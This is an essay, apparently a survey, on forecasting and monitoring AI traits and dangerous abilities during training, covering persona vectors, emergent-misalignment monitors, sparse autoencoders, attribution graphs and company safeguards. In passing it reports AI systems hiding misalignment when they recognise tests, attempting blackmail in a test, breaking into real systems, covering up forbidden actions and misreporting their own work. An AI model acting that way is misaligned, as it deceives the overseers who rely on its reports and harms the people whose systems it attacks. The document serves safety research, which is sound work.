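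We score a model by multiplying its activity by this direction, number by number, and adding the results. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's average activity on neutral questions is (1, 1) before fine-tuning. Its score is then 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If fine-tuning moves the activity to (3, 2), the score rises to 3.4 and we would expect more of the trait. If fine-tuning moves it to (5, −2) instead, the activity has moved more than twice as far, but the score is still 1.4. Real models have thousands of numbers instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

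Barez and colleagues report that movement along a persona vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait a model shows after fine-tuning. This correlation across finished models does not establish that a persona vector can reliably detect misalignment during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* used a persona vector for evil to monitor four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The vector missed 3.7% of the misaligned checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Combining seven directions, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, reduced these figures to 1.8% and 2.0%. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the misaligned checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

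Even the better monitor had a median lead of zero steps: it went off before the behaviour changed in 4 of 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The paper recommends it as a low-compute way to decide when to run more compute-intensive tests. The monitor also transferred badly to one of two larger models, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, where it missed every misaligned checkpoint. After recalibration on that model's own training runs, it still missed 16%. Recalibration didn't help much when a model was already misaligned at the start of fine-tuning.

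### Reading the training data first

The most useful forecast comes before fine-tuning begins. Researchers can run the training examples through the unmodified model and score them along the persona vector for a trait. If the training answers score higher than the model's own answers, training on them is likely to push the model towards that trait. Barez and colleagues say this works for whole datasets and for single examples.

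Generating the model's own answer to every question takes a lot of compute. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the score at the last token of the question from the average score over the training answer. It uses a direction for compliance to score ordinary instruction data that was not designed to be harmful. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made it much easier to get harmful answers from two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, but the models stayed safe after fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the training data by score and then measured the effect.

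*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) turns such signals into a probability that a particular failure will appear. It combines four measurements, all taken before fine-tuning. One measurement, how strongly the data point towards their worst failure of any kind, had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that later appeared. Another, how often the model already picks the misaligned answer in multiple-choice questions, was only a weak predictor.

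The results are more modest on a larger model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of training text for implanting false facts in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and scored both along eight persona vectors. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The authors wouldn't expect the same signal from text written differently. They add that the method can't flag a failure nobody has anticipated, "which is the case that matters" for screening real-world data.

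*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure fails to yield a vector, although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model could recover such a direction. In subliminal learning, as Barez and colleagues explain, a model can pick up another model's hidden bias by training on number sequences the other model wrote, and a person reading those numbers would see nothing wrong. Subliminal learning is a good reason to measure how a model responds to its data instead of only reading the data, and it is also a hard test for any such measurement.

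### Steering during training

A vector that predicts a trait might also prevent it. In preventative steering, researchers add the unwanted trait's persona vector to the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Suppose the training data would push the model 2 units towards sycophancy. If the researchers supply those 2 units, the model can already produce the training answers, so training should change the weights less in that direction. When they stop adding the vector after fine-tuning, the model should be roughly as sycophantic as it was before.

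Chen and Arditi recommended the method because it preserves models' scores on MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its other effects on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series, but steering only partly prevented the traits. Without steering, fine-tuning on data that showed the trait raised the models' trait scores to between 89 and 100%. With the strongest steering, the scores still ended at 28 to 76% for sycophancy and 70 to 95% for hallucination.

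The steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, which it wasn't aimed at. In the smaller Qwen model, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72% to 4%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. This side effect is welcome and may partly undo damage from the fine-tuning data. But steering against sycophancy made a Llama model slightly more compliant with harmful requests, from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones suggest that a persona vector represents more than the trait it is named after.

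### Forecasts from outside the model

These methods should be compared with ordinary testing, which works fairly well here. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In the seven runs with misalignment, the last checkpoint that still seemed safe had learned 93% of the task on average. A developer could stop training there. But "safe" meant no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

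Some changes in behaviour may also precede a change of character. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study of every checkpoint in the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, found that hallucination rose early in training on bad medical data, before malicious behaviour did.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a formula for how far bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. The rate in the training subject predicts the rate elsewhere:

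Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were roughly the same for all five models. With invented values of −2 and 0.8, the formula gives:

| Unsafe answers in the training subject | Position on the bell curve | Predicted position elsewhere | Unsafe answers elsewhere |
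|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 2% |
| 84% | 1 | −1.2 | 12% |
| 98% | 2 | −0.4 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.4 | 66% |

In the last two rows, the behaviour seems to have levelled off on the training subject but nearly doubles elsewhere. This might explain why misalignment seems to appear only after a model has learned its task. If so, the percentage scale is partly why the change is surprising, much as all-or-nothing scoring made gradual progress in arithmetic look sudden.

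The formula is less accurate for a model that wasn't used to fit it. For such models, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% in unsafe answers. The formula also depends on what happens inside the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour generally spread less to other subjects for the same rate of unsafe behaviour in the training subject. Changing the usual training settings made little difference to this relationship. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered.

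### A direction is less than a circuit

A persona vector shows that a model is becoming more sycophantic, but not which parts of the model produce the flattery, what triggers it, or why training on bad car advice should lead a model to suggest bank robbery. Because the vector is a difference between the averages for two sets of answers, it can also pick up other differences between them. The results of Tang and colleagues and the monitor's failure on a larger model are what we would expect if the vector correlates with the cause but doesn't isolate it.

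A deeper mismatch with the argument about circuits is that a change of character, unlike the arrival of induction heads, may not require a new circuit. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pre-training and still steer the model after post-training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that these directions are gateways to existing circuits, which fine-tuning only makes accessible. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and training on bad advice strengthens one who would give such advice, along with everything else that character would say. If this is right, successful forecasts of character changes are not evidence that the formation of circuits causes jumps.

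The same fact is an advantage for forecasting, though. Unlike someone watching for a new circuit, a developer who is about to fine-tune a model already has the persona directions and can measure them before training starts. A forecast can also be useful without a full explanation, as *DataShield* shows by sorting harmful training examples from safe ones. I find this reading more convincing for traits that someone has thought to name. For other traits, the lack of a mechanism matters because developers have no guide to where else they should look.

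Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, have begun to connect the two levels. They fine-tuned the same 3-billion-weight model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and found a direction for misalignment in each version. They then copied attention heads one at a time from the misaligned model into the original to see which moved its activity furthest along that direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. When they replaced each version's top five with the original heads, misaligned answers became rarer:

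| Training data | All heads fine-tuned | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Sports | 42% | 11% | 43% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between versions. These results are causal evidence about parts of the model, which a vector alone can't provide, but they come from nine test questions and a single base model. Some misalignment survived in every version. Haseeb and Tahir found the heads in models that were already misaligned and did not test whether those heads change before the behaviour does.

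## Whether a model that is explained is thereby transparent

A developer can correctly predict that a model will become more sycophantic without knowing which of its parts cause the sycophancy. Researchers who study circuits want to predict behavior, and they also want people to be able to check how a model reaches its outputs.

A model is transparent to someone who can find out from its internals how it produces its outputs, and can test whether that account is right. The account may cover a single answer, such as why the model wrote "Rome" after a particular sentence, or one ability, such as addition in the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded. It may also cover the whole model, and only then could the person rule out behavior they don't know about. Nearly all the successes so far concern single answers or single abilities.

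Transparency also depends on who can inspect the model. Tracing a circuit requires the weights, so a company can do it for its own model but its customers usually can't. A regulator who has the weights may still not understand a circuit diagram that a specialist can follow. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that it may widen as models grow.

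### Prediction and explanation come apart

A scaling law predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, but it doesn't explain how that model will work. The addition circuit explains the network's answers in detail, but researchers decoded it too late to forecast the jump. Howe's rule for induction heads falls between these two cases, because it relies on a known part of the circuit but doesn't explain the timing.

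An explanation can show when a forecast will fail. For example, Howe correctly predicted false alarms in the language built to fool the first rule. Someone who had only noticed that previous-token heads come before induction would have had no reason to expect the false alarms.

Predictions are a good test of explanations. Varma and colleagues' account of grokking became much more convincing when networks lost their ability to generalize under the conditions the theory had predicted. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations of language models the same way. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make it comply. Researchers who think they know why a model misbehaves can also predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the misbehavior,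 and then try it.

### Sparse autoencoders and their failures

To trace a circuit, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Single neurons seemed unsuitable because many respond to unrelated things, such as one that is active for both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction in activation space for each concept, which causes some interference between them.

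Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two numbers. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the second reads −0.5 instead of 0, which the network can correct by turning negative values into zero. If the first two are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Sparse autoencoders, which OpenAI's researchers used to find the toxic persona feature, are meant to recover such directions. In the basic version, the autoencoder takes a list of numbers x from inside the model and computes how active each feature is:

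a_i = max(0, e_i·x + c_i)

It then tries to rebuild the list from the active features:

x̂ = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

Here e_i is the pattern that feature i looks for, d_i is the direction it contributes, and b and c_i are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a_1 + a_2 + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises the use of features, so only a few are active at a time.

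An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activity exactly. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activity with the best autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. He suggested that many people outside the field didn't realise this, partly because nearly all papers on sparse autoencoders reported the change in loss on an ordinary scale. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor halves each time developers use 100 times as much compute. An autoencoder that doubles this part makes the model perform like one trained with 1% of the compute, even if the loss rises by only a few tenths. Researchers have to insert autoencoders at several layers to study a circuit, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

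Barez and colleagues list further problems. Some features never activate, and some duplicate each other. One concept may split into several narrow features. A general feature may stop responding to cases that a narrower one covers. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not respond to "snake". Training the autoencoder again with another random seed can produce different features, which makes it doubtful that either set matches the features the model itself uses.

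Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then reduced this work. The team had expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. They were useful for finding structure that nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model has learned any facts about a person or thing. The toxic persona feature was a discovery of this kind. When researchers already know what to look for, Google DeepMind thinks it is better to collect examples and study those directly.

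### How researchers trace circuits in production models

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which researchers there used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, produced individual answers. The method relies on transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to predict what an MLP will add to the residual stream from the MLP's input, rather than to reconstruct its own input. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

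The researchers swap the MLPs for transcoder features, which gives them a replacement model made of parts they can try to label. For the prompt they want to study, they copy the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the features get wrong. The replacement model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt. With the attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple:

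effect of feature s on feature t = (activity of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

The graph shows the active features as nodes and their effects as arrows. It is far too large to read at first, so the researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer and group similar features.

In the best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to a group of features for Texas, which joined with features for naming a capital to lead to "Austin". A weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers tested the longer path by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

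That is a convincing explanation of one answer. But Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The error nodes contain whatever the features failed to capture. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. This is a serious omission for studying abilities that appear suddenly, because Baherwani and colleagues found that attention patterns accounted for most of the difference between the last checkpoint without an ability and the first one with it.

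nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, tries to fill this gap in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One transcoder breaks each head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys, with about 10 to 20 features active at each token. An attention score then becomes a sum of matches between query features and key features, which a researcher could read in the same way as the rest of the graph.

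Features can also have misleading labels. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most and the words it makes more likely. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature fed into parts of the model that write colour codes for web pages. When the researchers suppressed this feature and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

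They then tested whether another model, Claude Opus 4.7, could tell such features apart. They gave it ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature would change the answer to a particular prompt, and the model had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions, which is little better than guessing. Its score improved modestly, to 0.355, when it also saw which later features each one connects to.

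The same confusion can arise in a safety investigation. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them led the model to attempt blackmail in a test scenario when strengthened. Judging by their connections, the others were about discussing desperation rather than acting on it.

### Tests for an explanation

An explanation should be faithful, meaning that the parts it names produce the behaviour. Researchers can test this by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and then, separately, the circuit itself. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces internal values with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

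Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writes that all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. The field therefore uses weaker tests to judge explanations.

An explanation should also be complete. If a circuit accounts for 80% of the variation in a behaviour, the remaining 20% might be noise, or it might come from a second mechanism that matters only in rare situations, and an average can't distinguish the two. Self-repair makes the problem harder, because the effect of removing a part depends on which other parts compensate for its loss.

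Finally, an explanation of a half-trained model should still hold at later checkpoints, or researchers should at least know when it stops holding. As with the name mover heads in Pythia, an explanation that describes a stage of the computation can outlast one that names a particular head. Relying on sparse autoencoders makes this harder, because features may differ between checkpoints either because the model changed or just because retraining the autoencoder gave a different result.

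### Two laboratories change course

Nanda, who now leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, as he and his colleagues did with the addition network. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up this goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

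One reason Google DeepMind gives is that progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Another is that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. When a model samples its own text, reads it and acts on the result, a circuit for a single token covers very little of what happened. A third reason is that models had begun to show behaviour that matters for safety, so researchers no longer had to rely on toy examples.

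When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. The method that worked best derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of work to develop, did no better.

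Interventions to remove a model's awareness of being tested are a good argument that partial understanding can be useful. They don't make the model transparent, since nobody had to learn how it recognised a test. Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to verify whether a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness or from a side effect of the intervention. A better account of the mechanism would help to tell these apart.

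In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda discussed how much understanding would be enough. Wiblin's summary is that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. Researchers would then catch a given concept about 81% of the time if the misses were random. But the misses may not be random, because the concepts that are hardest to detect could be the unfamiliar ones that matter most.

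Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the change of course. One argued that important discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress happens in small steps. Other people thought the change was overdue. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that more than a decade of research gives little reason to expect detailed knowledge of neurons and circuits to translate into practical control.

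Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Developers have more need to inspect a model's activity directly, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Until recently, overseers could learn a lot by reading the steps a model wrote before its answer, but these steps are becoming a less reliable source of information. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without them. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

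Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did and explain it in terms the public can follow. For this purpose, a reliable account of one incident is more useful than a partial description of the whole model.

Some of Anthropic's newer tools are designed for such questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models. One describes a list of numbers from inside the model being studied, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

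Anyone can read such a description, so it is far more accessible than a circuit diagram. However, training rewards the two models for rebuilding the numbers and not explicitly for the accuracy of the description, so they could settle on wording that lets them rebuild the numbers but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In the Dallas example, it might show "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". It averages estimates from many positions in a text, and some of these estimates are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the model's activity into clusters and largely discarding those that gave poor results. The new version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning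 more reliably, but a list of concepts still doesn't show how the model got from one to the next.

### The case for full understanding

Gao, who works at OpenAI, thinks it is too early to give up on full understanding. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but the overall picture may be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. This matters because future AI systems may be very different from current ones.

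His evidence is that circuits have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 predicts who receives something, the same kind of problem as the Anna, Tom and keys example. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result fully in a day. They also use a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness.

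But these circuits came from new models trained to have few connections, not from existing ones. A model built to be explained is easier to explain, and Gao acknowledges that this complicates the comparison. He thinks the method could be extended to existing models, and he hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, from 2018. Even that would be valuable mainly as a step towards understanding larger models.

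One reader replied that full understanding is impossible because a model contains more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Asking for a perfect answer to only one question at a time doesn't help, the reader argued, because researchers would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. And if they settle for more reliable answers, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. This seems right as an objection to the word "fully", but it is a weaker objection to the research itself, which the same reader wanted to see continue. Gao also concedes that the full goal may be out of reach.

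### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars, found in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

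InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to understand, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in the network's design. When he retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated concepts together as superposition would suggest.

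For language models, his evidence is more preliminary. He studies a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls these its two poles. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, an OpenAI project he had started found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on how much weak activity a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

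He suggests that much of the remaining confusion comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these were unrelated. If this pattern is common, a neuron's history would help explain what the neuron detects. Neurons would also be convenient for monitoring training, because the same ones exist at every checkpoint and nobody has to train an autoencoder to find them.

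Later work supports part of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, found that neurons are sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the word "John" in both cases.

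Critics doubt that understanding a model's neurons is enough to understand the model. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings are understood.

The number of neurons involved shows why both sides can be partly right. The companion paper kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by 2.9%, though Bushnaq's argument about autoencoders shows that even a small rise in loss can represent a lot of training. In a 40-layer model, 320 neurons per layer is still 12,800 neurons for a single token, each of which may be easy to describe while their combined effect is not.

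inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how this changes with size, using 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. With the same permitted rise in loss, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed was about twenty times as high. Larger models may therefore be sparser and still take more work to explain.

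Superposition may persist in some parts of a model even if other parts have little of it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little in the neurons because the interference would add too much noise. Linsefors does expect it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater. If so, researchers could read the neurons but would still have to separate the overlapping signals that pass between them.

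testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the original reasons for studying circuits was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description based on the texts that usually activate a neuron may be accurate for those texts and still miss what the neuron does in an unusual situation.

How useful a neuron is depends only partly on how readable it is. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the usefulness of readable neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that fine-tuning had hidden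 in a model.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. For most of the methods they tested, evidence from the neurons suggested that the model still had the knowledge and that training had only blocked access to it, even though the model got the test questions wrong.

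## What advance warning would do for safety, and the objections

A company that judged those models by their answers alone would have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was gone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes many of the risks of AI to developers' inability to see inside their models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he discussed harmful actions that nobody intended, such as deceiving people or seeking power. He wrote that because developers don't understand the mechanisms of their models, "we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors, and therefore struggle to rule them out". He added that asking a model about its intentions is unreliable for the same reason as asking people whether they are terrorists.

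Amodei also thought that the opacity of models kept people from agreeing about the danger. Nobody had caught a model planning deceit outside artificial experiments, so the debate rested on theory, which some found compelling and others laughable. That part of the essay is now out of date, because by 2026 AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and people could tell without looking inside the models.

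Amodei hoped for a kind of brain scan that would find a wide range of problems in a finished model. Developers would scan the model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do. Barez and colleagues are more concerned with models still in training. Suppose a company tests a model on day 40 of a 60-day run and finds that the model can't break into a well-protected computer. If such abilities grew steadily, the company could compare the scores from days 20, 30 and 40 and estimate the score on day 60. If they arrive in jumps, the day-40 result is accurate, but only for a version of the model that the company will never release. Tests on smaller models have the same weakness. If there is a precursor, the company could use it to learn something about day 60 that it can't learn from the scores so far.

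### What a developer could do with the notice

The most modest use of advance warning is deciding when to test thoroughly for a dangerous ability, since such tests take experts and time. To assess its model Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with specialists who set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system (*Path to Astra*, 2026). No company can repeat that at every checkpoint, but it could do so when it gets a warning.

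Testing a model for an ability can also do harm if nobody expects the model to have it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. With advance warning, a developer can move a model to an isolated network before anyone asks it to attack something.

Advance warning also gives developers time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI had that time in biology, and in June 2025, as its models approached the company's "High" threshold, it set out the extra protections it was preparing. It had no such warning in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company concluded on the night of 6 August, after several days of test results, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in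 Astra. It paused all internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful outcomes, stayed on hold until 28 August.

If Howe's proportion held for hacking, an ability that appeared on day 50 would come with about eight days' notice, which is useful but less than half of the three weeks OpenAI needed.

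The most ambitious use is to change the run so that the ability never arrives.

### One ability taken through the loop

Barez and colleagues describe how this might work as a four-step loop. A company about to start a 60-day run could, for example, apply it to the ability that worried OpenAI: finding unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploiting them without human help.

1. The company monitors a precursor. Suppose research on smaller models has found attention heads that track whether a program still needs a piece of memory it has released, which is a common source of security flaws, and that these heads form before a model can exploit such flaws. The company scores them from 0 to 1 at every checkpoint and also records the model's success on practice programs.

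2. It sets a limit before training starts, say 0.4, and writes down what will happen if two checkpoints in a row exceed it. Training will stop, the model will move to an isolated network, and a named group of people will decide what to do.

3. It intervenes. On day 42 the score exceeds the limit for the second time, so the company goes back to the checkpoint from day 38, removes worked examples of attacks from the remaining training text, and resumes.

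4. It tests again, and keeps testing until the end of the run. It also fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few hundred attacks. If the ability comes back after so little training, the company has only suppressed it.

No published system does all of this at scale, according to Barez and colleagues, although researchers have demonstrated individual steps. The example also assumes a known precursor for hacking. Finding one is the hardest part, and nobody has done it.

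The limit in step 2 depends on how much a false alarm wastes. Barez and colleagues describe research by Biderman and colleagues (2023) on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text. In that case, a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm only wastes a cheap trial run, so many false alarms are acceptable. In a frontier run, a false alarm could waste days of training on tens of thousands of chips. A company could reasonably respond to a weak signal with extra tests and roll back only after a strong one.

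Step 3 has some support. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models didn't acquire the knowledge, and it was hard to teach it to them later by fine-tuning. But the researchers filtered from the start, which requires no warning if developers already know which ability to prevent and which text teaches it. A warning is more useful where filtering everything in advance would cost too much, or where nobody expected the ability.

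Filtering can also have side effects. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of what remained.

Another difficulty is that a company may want to sell the ability it is warned about. OpenAI wants models that are good at hacking, because defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers do, and it planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users. Such a company would use a warning to prepare for the ability rather than prevent it. Prevention is the more natural response to a warning about deception, which nobody wants to sell.

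### What companies require now

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of danger. A model that reaches the High level must have safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Critical rule is hard to meet on time without a forecast, because a test can detect a dangerous ability only once the model has it. OpenAI dealt with this in August 2026 by acting as soon as it could not rule the ability out, more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached the level.

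Anthropic's policy commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A model can go through much of its training in that time, so these reports can't substitute for monitoring the model during training.

At least one company now requires monitoring of its models' internal activity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes detectors that read this activity at every token a model generates. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this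 monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

This has much in common with the loop, including a response agreed in advance. But the detectors check for signs of what a model is doing at that moment, such as stealing data, rather than forecasting what it will be able to do later.

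Companies still find some problems very late. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a forecast based on the trend would have been wrong.

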